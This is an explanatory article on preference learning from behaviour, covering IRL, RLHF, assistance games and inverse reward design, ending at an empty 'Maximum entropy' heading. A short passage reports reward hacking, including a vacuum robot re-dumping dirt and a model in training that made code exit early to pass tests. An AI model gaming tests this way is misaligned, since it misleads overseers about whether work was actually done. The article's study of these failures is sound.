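# Learning human preferences from behaviour rather than from a reward signal

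## What separates a reward signal, an inferred reward and a record of behaviour?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that works out what people want from what they do, choose or say, so that a machine can act on it. It is most closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Someone has to supply those numbers. Preference learning instead starts from evidence such as a log of a driver's turns, answers to "which of these two is better?" or a person reaching for an off switch. Researchers in both fields use the word "reward" for at least three different things, and whether a machine needs a reward depends a good deal on which one they mean.

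### A commuter, a bus and a taxi

A commuter travels to work each morning either by bus, which costs £2 and takes 40 minutes, or by taxi, which costs £12 and takes 15. The commuter takes the bus on 80% of days.

The state is everything about the morning that affects the choice and its consequences, such as the weather, the hour and the money left in the commuter's account. The action is taking the bus or a taxi. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If all mornings are alike, the commuter's policy is to take the bus with probability 0.8 and a taxi with probability 0.2. If instead it rains one day in five and the commuter takes a taxi exactly when it rains, the tally is the same but the policy is different, because the weather determines the action. An observer who didn't record the weather could not tell these two commuters apart. For simplicity, the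 rest of this example assumes that all mornings are alike.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Suppose each pound spent counts as −1 and each minute of travel as −0.2, so a minute is worth 20p to the commuter. A 40-minute bus ride that costs £2 then scores −2 − 8 = −10, and a 15-minute taxi ride that costs £12 scores −12 − 3 = −15, so the bus is better by five points.

Return is the total reward over a course of action, usually with later rewards discounted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a sum in which the reward at step h is multiplied by γ^h, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Four bus rides followed by a taxi on Friday give a return of −55 without discounting. With γ = 0.9 the return is about −44.2, and moving the taxi to Monday makes it −46.0, because the expensive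 day now comes first. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is an expectation because both the world and the policy may involve chance.

In this example the best policy is to take the better option each day, since today's trip has no effect on tomorrow's. That changes if the commuter has a travel budget of £25 a week, because a taxi on Monday then rules out one on a wet Thursday. Researchers therefore distinguish the reward of an action, which is immediate, from its value, which is the expected return including later consequences. The standard formal model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, the starting conditions and the discount factor.

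### Three things with one name

Now give the commuter a machine assistant that is to book the morning's journey.

The assistant might receive a reward signal. After each trip, the commuter types in a rating, or a program subtracts the fare and 20p a minute and sends the result. The assistant receives −10 or −15 and adjusts, without having to know the formula.

Or the assistant might see only the commuter's past journeys, without scores, and try to infer a reward function that explains them. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Nobody observes the function directly, so it is a hypothesis about the commuter, judged by how well it explains their choices.

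*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) combines a reward signal and an inferred reward in a single set-up. A learner acts, receives rewards and uses its whole history of states, actions and rewards to choose its next action. A second program, the predictor, observes the same history without the rewards and has to estimate the reward function (or, where actions have later consequences, the values of those actions). The predictor is therefore inferring the same quantity that the learner receives as a signal.

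A reward model is a trained network that estimates a reward function from human data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the data are usually comparisons, in which people say which of two outputs or courses of action is better. The network learns to score the preferred option higher, and its scores are then used to train a policy. The policy therefore receives numbers while it learns, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but these numbers are estimates. Kaufmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. First, researchers tacitly assume that the estimated reward leads to the same best policy as the true one. Second, they fit the model to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and this mismatch can produce a worse policy than the fit would suggest.

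A record of behaviour contains no rewards. In this field, a demonstration lists the states a person encountered and the actions they took. For example, it might record that the person took the bus on a dry Tuesday.

### From human data to a policy

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it as ordinary supervised learning, in which the designer collects pairs of states and actions, chooses a form for the policy and a measure of how far its actions fall from the expert's, and minimises that measure. Suppose the commuter took the bus on 80 of 100 recorded mornings and a taxi on the other 20. The record is most likely when the bus probability p maximises p^80 × (1 − p)^20, which gives p = 0.8. An assistant that samples from the cloned policy books a taxi one morning in five, while one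 that always takes the most likely action never books one. Neither assistant represents why the commuter prefers the bus.

A less direct method is to infer a reward function first and then plan with it. IRL does this from demonstrations, but it also needs a way to compute, or find by trial, which policy would do best under a candidate reward. It produces both a reward function and a policy. The reward function is useful when the world changes. Suppose a tram opens that costs £4 and takes 25 minutes. The cloned policy has no entry for trams, but an assistant with the reward function above scores the tram at −4 − 5 = −9, better than the bus at −10, and books it. Gammelli and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. Cloning may teach it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited, whereas IRL may learn a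 preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs.

But the gain depends on inferring the right function. The commuter's 80% record fits 10p a minute as well as 20p, and at 10p the bus scores −6 and the tram −6.5, so the assistant should stay with the bus. The problem of identifiability is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function.

RLHF also infers a reward before it trains a policy, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The remaining option is to train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known version. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) had already noted in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot in preference-based reinforcement learning might compute a policy that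 agrees with the comparisons without explicitly recovering a reward. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, hardly anyone used this approach for a long time, until the fine-tuning of language models revived interest in it.

| Route | Data from people | What else it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or predict the actions (behaviour cloning) | Demonstrations | A form for the policy and a measure of error | A policy |
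| Infer a reward from actions, then plan (IRL) | Demonstrations | An assumption about how people choose; a way to find the best policy for a given reward | A reward function and a policy |
| Infer a reward from comparisons, then train (RLHF) | Comparisons | An assumption about how people compare; a run of reinforcement learning | A reward model and a policy |
| Train the policy directly on comparisons (such as DPO) | Comparisons | An assumption about how people compare | A policy |

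### What connects a choice to a reward

Three of the four rows mention an assumption about how people choose or compare. The simplest such assumption, that people always take the best option, fits the commuter's record poorly. If the mornings are alike and the bus is better, a perfect chooser never takes a taxi. The mixed record would then show only that the commuter is indifferent between the two, which seems wrong for someone who takes the bus four days in five.

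The usual remedy is Boltzmann choice, under which better options are more likely but not certain. In the simplest form that Jeon and colleagues give, the formula is:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here C is the set of options open to the person, and c is the one they choose. The function r gives an option's reward, or its return or value if the option takes several steps. "exp" is the exponential function. The sum Σ over every option c′ in C makes the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

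With rewards of −10 and −15, a β of 0.277 gives the commuter an 80% probability of taking the bus, and a β of 1 gives 99.3%. When there are two options, the probability depends only on β multiplied by the gap between their rewards. At 10p a minute the gap is 7.5 points instead of 5, and a β of 0.185 again gives 80%. The record of choices therefore can't be used to distinguish a strong preference with erratic choices from a mild preference with consistent ones.

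Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the choice probabilities that fit this description, Boltzmann choice assumes the least beyond it, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds a justification borrowed from thermodynamics, in which finding the best option takes effort. It also points to a rival family, random-utility models, in which people maximise perfectly over values disturbed by random noise. The two coincide for one particular noise distribution. None of this shows that people actually choose this way, but the formula is convenient, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model. That paper says β is normally a single fixed number for the noisiness of all the feedback, and proposes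 letting it vary from one judgement to the next.

Comparisons have a formula of their own, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

τ₁ and τ₂ (tau) are the two courses of action or outputs, the sign ≻ means "preferred to", and R(τ) is the return of each. This is Boltzmann choice with two options and β set to 1, as one can check by dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by exp(R(τ₁)). To fit a reward model, researchers adjust its parameters until the product of these probabilities, taken over all the comparisons in the data, is as large as possible. If the commuter is asked 100 times which trip was better and says "the bus" 80 times, the best fit makes R(bus) − R(taxi) equal to the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. That is the five-point gap multiplied by 0.277: the scale of the fitted reward has absorbed β. Only the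 difference matters, so adding a thousand to both returns would change nothing.

On this view, demonstrations and comparisons are the same kind of evidence, a choice from a set of options. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to behaviour that does not look like feedback. A person who switches a robot off could have left it on, and so has in effect compared the robot stopping where it is with the robot carrying on with what it was about to do.

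To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to know what the options were. In a comparison the observer can see both options, but in a demonstration they have to guess what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If a commuter never cycles to work, for example, that is evidence about their preferences only if they have a bicycle.

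### Receiving a reward and representing one

People who ask whether reward learning is necessary may be asking whether a machine must receive rewards to learn what to do, or whether it must represent a reward, that is, contain a component that scores situations and actions. Existing methods cover all four combinations, so answering one question does not settle the other. Much ordinary reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning that the agent receives rewards and improves its policy without building a model of the reward function. IRL represents a reward without receiving one. Behaviour cloning does neither, and RLHF does both, although the numbers its policy receives come from a learned model.

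A machine can fairly clearly learn useful behaviour without an external reward signal, since behaviour cloning does so. Whether it should represent a reward is harder to settle. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, hold that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". The tram example supports their view. But *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy provably performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. So a represented reward can evidently be useful without being correct, at least in the setting where the expert gave the demonstrations.

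In a weak sense, the cloned policy also represents a reward. If we assume Boltzmann choice, we can use its two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, to compute the same reward difference of 1.39 that a reward model would have learned. But the policy does not divide the 1.39 into money and minutes, which the assistant needs when the tram opens. IRL could not find that division in this record either. It would need records of the commuter's choices at other fares or journey times.

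## Why learn from what people do instead of supplying a reward?

Learning from behaviour is useful mainly for the many tasks where nobody can write the reward formula correctly. Where success is easy to check, as in chess, programmers write the reward themselves and have little reason to infer it. The commuter could also write the formula down, telling the assistant to subtract one point for each pound and 0.2 for each minute.

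### Things a written reward leaves out

Suppose the commuter wrote the formula with buses and taxis in mind, and the booking app later adds motorcycle taxis that cost £3 and take 12 minutes. A motorcycle trip scores −3 − 2.4 = −5.4, better than the bus at −10, so the assistant books one. The commuter is afraid of motorcycles, but the formula has no term for fear because neither original option needed one.

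*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent has to optimise an approximation of it, called a proxy. A proxy can fail even when it looks sensible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues repeat a textbook example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over.

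The same thing happens in the training of language models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from OpenAI in which a model in training was rewarded when the code it wrote passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program stop early and report success. Because of a bug in the set-up, this counted as a pass even though some of the tests had not run.

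These cases show that written rewards go wrong, but they don't show that learned rewards work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats a reward inferred from people's choices as another proxy, with errors that an agent can also exploit. Still, behaviour may reveal preferences that nobody thought to write down. If the commuter has turned down forty motorcycle offers, those refusals are evidence of the fear.

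### Trade-offs people cannot state, and records nobody has to buy

A designer who has listed everything that matters still has to decide how much weight to give each item. Few commuters could say how much a minute is worth to them, but their choices between a bus and a taxi at different fares would narrow the figure down. Abbeel and Ng use driving as their example, because people find it hard to write down how its different aims trade off, but a driver can demonstrate the task.

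But their algorithm only weighs the features it is given. If those features don't include motorcycles, no number of demonstrations will give them a weight. So the argument from trade-offs is good, but a method built on it helps much less with omitted features, which were the problem with the commuter's formula.

Behaviour can also be easier to collect than ratings or comparisons. Someone has to request each rating or comparison and someone else has to spend time answering, whereas a bus company already holds the journey records of thousands of passengers. A demonstration can also carry more information. The answer to a question with two options conveys at most one bit, while a route across a city is a choice among a vast number of routes. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot that could choose which kind of feedback to request did best by requesting demonstrations at first, then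 comparisons to refine the reward once it had a rough estimate.

But a large record isn't necessarily informative. A million mornings with the same two fares and journey times would still not show how much the commuter values a minute. Behaviour isn't always free to collect, either. A person who steers a robot arm to teach it a task is working for the robot's designer, just as a rater is. The cost argument therefore applies mainly to what people do anyway, and designers have the least control over what that behaviour covers.

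### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists tried to work from choices alone long before machine learning. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, the unobservable satisfaction that consumers supposedly maximise. His aim, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He relied instead on a condition that an observer can check, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who picks x when y is available does not pick y on another occasion when x is available.

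*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what became of the plan. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of the condition implies everything about demand that the older theory did. Anyone whose choices satisfy it behaves as if they were maximising some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of choices. Work meant to abolish utility had thus produced the tools for computing it. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices among new options, much as the assistant did with the tram.

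Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced machine learning to the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and named it inverse reinforcement learning. Russell's aim was partly to find out whether reinforcement learning is a good model of how animals and people learn, which requires inferring the reward, if any, behind their behaviour. Russell notes that econometricians had already worked on a version of the problem. The same inference would also let a machine learn a task by watching someone perform it.

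### Sen's objection and the replies

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised inferring people's preferences from their choices. His *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each stays silent because they feel they shouldn't let a partner down. An observer who equates choice with preference must conclude that each prefers silence, even though each would like the lighter sentence and is silent only because they are following a rule. *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) makes the general point that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not make the person better off.

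*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses a second example of Sen's, which violates the weak axiom itself. A guest who would like an apple leaves the last one in the bowl out of politeness, but takes one if there are two. The guest has chosen nothing over an apple in the first case and reversed that choice in the second, yet nobody would call the guest confused.

One reply is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple differs from taking one of two, and once the observer lists these as separate options, the inconsistency disappears. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theorist must therefore refer to the person's state of mind when listing the options, though not when defining the preference. This approach also handles mistaken beliefs. Beck uses Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing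 it is avocado. The observer should list the option Sam chose as "avocado", because recording a preference for wasabi would lead to wrong predictions about what Sam will eat next.

If any circumstance can count as part of an option, no two choices are ever inconsistent and no choice helps predict the next one. The observer therefore needs some prior idea of which circumstances matter to people. The commuter who takes taxis only in the rain is a milder case of the same problem.

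Other defenders limit the claim to economics, where they take a preference to be only a concise description of a pattern of choices. Beck calls this view behaviourism. An economist who holds it may still tell a waiter that they prefer red wine, in the ordinary sense of the word. Critics object that such a preference can't explain a choice, since a choice can't cause itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many cases under one pattern, without citing causes. Beck rejects the revival of behaviourism, arguing that economists get the same advantages by treating preferences as mental states defined by what they do, without committing to an account of how the brain produces them.

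The narrow reading may be enough for an economist forecasting bus fares, but not for a designer whose machine is meant to serve the commuter. The machine needs information about what would be good for the commuter, which the narrow reading deliberately leaves out. In practice, IRL researchers have kept Samuelson's evidence and dropped the definition. They treat the reward as hidden and infer it from choices, which requires assumptions about the person. If those assumptions leave no room for politeness, they will produce the wrong reward for Sen's guest.

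### Assistance games

A robot can infer the correct reward function and still misuse it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot watching someone in the morning can infer a strong desire for coffee, and that it should then try to get coffee for the person, not for itself. They also object that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the person is an expert who simply does the task while the robot watches, since watching someone make a cup of coffee may not show the robot where the spare beans are.

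Their proposal is a game with two players, a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later researchers usually call an assistance game. The rules are:

- The reward function depends on a parameter θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is at the start.
- At each step both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.
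- Both receive the same reward, which θ determines, but the robot doesn't observe it while it is learning.

The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Each human action is evidence about θ, so the robot has a reason to learn from it. The human has a reason to teach because the robot's later actions will earn reward for them both.

A small example in the 2016 paper shows how teaching changes behaviour. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

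When θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.02 on their own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

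The same calculation gives the range of θ in which the human should teach the robot. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only at θ = 1/2. A robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour would therefore misread a human who is trying to teach it.

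Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the effect with simulated humans who guided a robot around a grid. The robot used a standard IRL method in every case. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, it performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. The experts went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

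The set-up requires a lot of both players. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that they start with the same probabilities. This lets the human work out what the robot currently believes and choose actions accordingly, but real users can't see what the robot believes. The 2016 paper acknowledges that programming both players to follow a joint plan is infeasible, although it assumes they do so when calculating the best pair of policies.

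Size has been another obstacle. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used about ten possible rewards or fewer, on small grids, with goals such as collecting lemons. Its own game has about 10^400 possible rewards. When there are several humans, they may also have reasons to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which each person first chooses among the options for themselves and the robot then maximises the total reward for everyone. Exaggerating a preference means picking a worse option for oneself, which reduces the incentive to lie.

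### A stated reward is also something a person did

If actions are evidence about what someone wants, then writing a reward function is evidence too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target. Alice has grass and dirt paths in mind, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward was never meant to cover, and may drive straight in if it takes the reward literally.

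Their robot asks instead which true rewards would have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that a designer tends to write a reward that works well in the places they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula is Boltzmann choice again, with the rewards Alice could have written as the options. The training ground contained no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. Both explain Alice's choice equally well, so the robot remains unsure about lava, though it is fairly confident about grass.

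A robot that is uncertain about the true reward ignores that uncertainty if it maximises its average estimate, because an average is just another reward function. The researchers' robot instead sampled several plausible rewards and scored each path by the worst of them. In simulated landscapes that were 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally, even when no sensor reading directly identified lava. The advantage shrank when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

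Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest that it use its uncertainty to decide when to ask Alice a question. In the commuter's case, the assistant would notice that a formula with a penalty for motorcycles would have led to the same bookings as the one it received, and would check before booking the first motorcycle. The method can't recover a true reward outside the set it starts with, so this works only if that set includes a formula with a penalty for motorcycles.

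One of the paper's approximations shows how similar a stated reward is to a demonstration. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, treats that behaviour as Alice's demonstration, and runs IRL on it. The more it trusts Alice as a reward designer, the more demonstrations it assumes it has seen.

Jeon and colleagues' *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extends this treatment to almost any signal from a person. In every case, as in their off-switch example, the machine's designer first lists what the person could have done instead, then translates each possibility into behaviour that a reward function can score.

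| What the person does | What they could have done | What the machine compares |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes a robot arm aside | Pushed it differently | The paths that would follow from each push |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | The paths that fit each instruction |
| Praises or punishes a robot | The opposite | What the robot did and what the person expected |
| Writes a reward function | Written another one | The behaviour each would produce in training |

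The row on praise is the most relevant to the contrast between behaviour and a reward signal. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the +1s and −1s it receives. But Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Suppose the commuter types "bad" after a bus ride that took 50 minutes instead of 40. An ordinary learner would lower its estimate of the bus, while one that accounts for expectations would infer that the commuter would have preferred the usual ride, which is no evidence in favour of taxis.

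Whether a rating is a reward signal or a piece of behaviour depends on how the machine uses it. A learner that maximises its ratings has an incentive to forge them, but one that uses ratings as evidence about a person learns nothing about that person from a forged rating, provided it accounts for the forgery.

The drawback of learning from behaviour is that it depends on a model of the person, which has to allow for their mistakes. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, the machine may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

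### Preferences in the state of a room

People leave evidence of what they want even when nobody records their actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that Alice asks to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to mention it. But she has been living in the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she wants it unbroken.

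Some invented numbers show how much that can reveal. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all crossings. If Alice doesn't care, the vase had a (1/2)^10 chance of surviving, or about one in a thousand. If she does care, it would almost certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if she cares than if she doesn't. We can't learn from the carpet whether Alice likes walking on it, because it would look the same either way.

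For each candidate reward, Shah and colleagues' algorithm adds up the probabilities of every history that could have ended in the room as the robot finds it, assuming that Alice made Boltzmann choices. It searches for the reward that makes the present state most likely, and the robot then combines this reward with its instructions. For this to work, the researchers gave the robot a correct model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features, assumptions they call unrealistic.

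The researchers compared the method with two simpler safeguards in small simulated worlds. One penalises any departure from the features of the starting state, and the other penalises any loss of the ability to reach other states. All three kept the robot from breaking the vase. When the researchers added a moving toy train, the first safeguard made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in the same place. In a world with apple trees and a basket holding two apples, where the robot had no instructions, only the new method led it to pick apples. Only the new method led the robot to keep the train supplied with batteries without being asked, because one battery was already missing and the train was running. Even there, the inferred reward was slightly wrong, since it included a penalty for batteries.

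The method failed when the researchers moved the vase away from any route Alice would sensibly have taken but left it on the robot's route. The simpler safeguards still protected the vase, but the new method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through it. Alice had never had an occasion to break the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot in this test was given Alice's starting position. Without that information, it has to account for histories in which she passed close to the vase, and the intact vase is again evidence that she cared about it.

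## How is a reward function inferred from actions?

Usually, many reward functions explain the same recorded actions, including a useless one that gives every action the same score. The main algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) differ in how they choose among these functions and in how much planning that choice requires.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy and the person always takes the best action. The action taken in each state must then be at least as valuable as every alternative. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the state. All the actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so only their consequences matter:

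Σ P(s′ | s, a*) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), for every state s and action a

Here a* is the action the person takes in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. V(s′) is the expected return from s′ if the person follows their policy. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each inequality is linear in them and a standard linear-programming solver can solve the whole set.

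The same reasoning applies to the commuter, although the reward there depends on the trip itself. Suppose a stricter commuter always takes the bus (£2, 40 minutes) over the taxi (£12, 15 minutes). If each pound costs this commuter a points and each minute costs b points, the bus is at least as good whenever 10a ≥ 25b, so a minute is worth at most 40p. The choices are consistent with 20p, 10p or nothing, and also with a = b = 0, where neither money nor time matters to the commuter.

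Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They propose picking the reward that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. This is only a heuristic, and it can give odd answers. If a and b can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the gap between bus and taxi is widest when a = 1 and b = −1, which describes a commuter who hates spending money and enjoys every minute on the bus.

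In practice, observers usually have a finite set of recorded journeys rather than a complete policy. Ng and Russell proposed that these observers guess a reward that favours the recorded journeys over the policies found so far, compute the best policy for that reward, add it to the list and repeat these steps. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) calls the original procedure "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

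### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but aimed only to perform as well as the expert. They noticed that matching the expert's averages is enough. A commuter who takes the bus on 80% of days spends £4 and 35 minutes a day on average. An assistant whose bookings also average £4 and 35 minutes earns the same average reward, whatever a pound and a minute are worth to the commuter.

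A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the k features that describe each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features with weights w, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π). If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, two policies whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other have expected returns within ε of each other.

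The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the list starts with "always take a taxi", which averages £12 and 15 minutes. The expert spends £8 less and takes 20 minutes more, so the algorithm first guesses a reward that penalises cost and favours longer journeys. The best policy for that reward is "always take the bus". A mixture of 80% bus and 20% taxi matches the expert's average cost and time exactly, so no weights can separate the two and the algorithm stops. It has matched the expert's bookings even though the only reward it guessed implies that the commuter enjoys long journeys.

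With the mixture, the learner draws one of the listed policies at the start of each run and keeps to it. If a run lasts a week, the assistant books only buses in four weeks out of five and only taxis in the fifth. The averages match those of a commuter who takes one taxi every week, but the behaviour is quite different.

To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have this many demonstrations:

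m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k / δ)

The number of states does not appear in the formula. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 16,384 squares, which they divided into 64 regions with one feature each. It approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. In a driving simulator, the method reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the considerate style and +0.234 for the destructive one. The simulator evidence is weaker than the grid evidence because the researchers chose the final policies by inspection and had no true reward to score them against.

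### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches the expert's averages also matches the expert's faults. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removes that ceiling by treating the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses a policy ψ (psi), and an opponent, who chooses the weights:

max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(expert)]

The opponent picks the weights that make the learner score worst relative to the expert, and the learner picks the policy that does best against such an opponent. The learner can always at least match the expert. To do better, it also needs to know whether each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire build this in by making every weight zero or positive and defining the features so that more is always better.

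If the commuter's taxis always take a detour that costs £14 and lasts 20 minutes, feature matching will reproduce the detour. If the weights are restricted so that money and time both count against a trip, the assistant will instead book the direct route, which costs £12 and takes 15 minutes, because it is better under any permitted weights. That choice will be wrong if the commuter likes the detour's view of the river, since no feature describes the view.

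Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight from the features on which that policy beats the expert to those on which it does worse, and repeats. The number of rounds it needs grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k.

In the researchers' own driving simulator, an expert who drove fast and ignored other cars had 1.1 collisions a second. Feature matching had the same collision rate, while the new method drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions a second. A deliberately terrible expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions a second and frequent trips onto the grass. The new method then drove at medium speed with no collisions. But it produced the same results when it had no expert, so the improvement on the terrible driver probably came more from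 what the designers knew about the features than from the demonstrations.

### Keeping several explanations in play

Observers who settle on one reward hide how unsure they should be. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaces the single answer with a probability for every candidate. The observer starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any evidence, and updates it:

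P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R), where P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a, R))

Π means "multiply over all the recorded actions". Q*(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, if the reward function is R. The second formula is Boltzmann choice, so an occasional action that would be a mistake under R makes R less probable without ruling it out.

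More data can make the observer more certain. Suppose the observer knows that β is 0.277 when a pound counts as one point, and considers only two hypotheses, both equally likely: a minute is worth 20p to the commuter, or it is worth 10p. The chance of a bus is then 80% under the first hypothesis and 89% under the second. After ten mornings with eight bus rides, the probability of 20p is 58%. After 100 mornings with 80 bus rides, it is 97%. An observer who did not know β could not tell the two hypotheses apart.

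The prior can also include outside knowledge, such as an expectation that most states carry no reward. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior that favours small rewards. They also prove that an observer can minimise expected loss by planning with the average of the candidate rewards. The resulting policy, unlike the lava-avoiding robot's, gives no special protection against the worst case.

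In simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with imperfect agents as the experts, the Bayesian method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true reward and the best policy. But it takes a lot of computation. The algorithm can't evaluate every possible reward function, so it takes a random walk among them and records how often it visits each one. At each step it must solve a planning problem to find Q* for a new reward. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by keeping the current best policy and repairing it only when the new reward changes which action is best. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead walks among possible Q-values and computes the reward from them, which requires little more than subtracting the discounted value of what follows an action from the value of that action.

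### Maximum entropy

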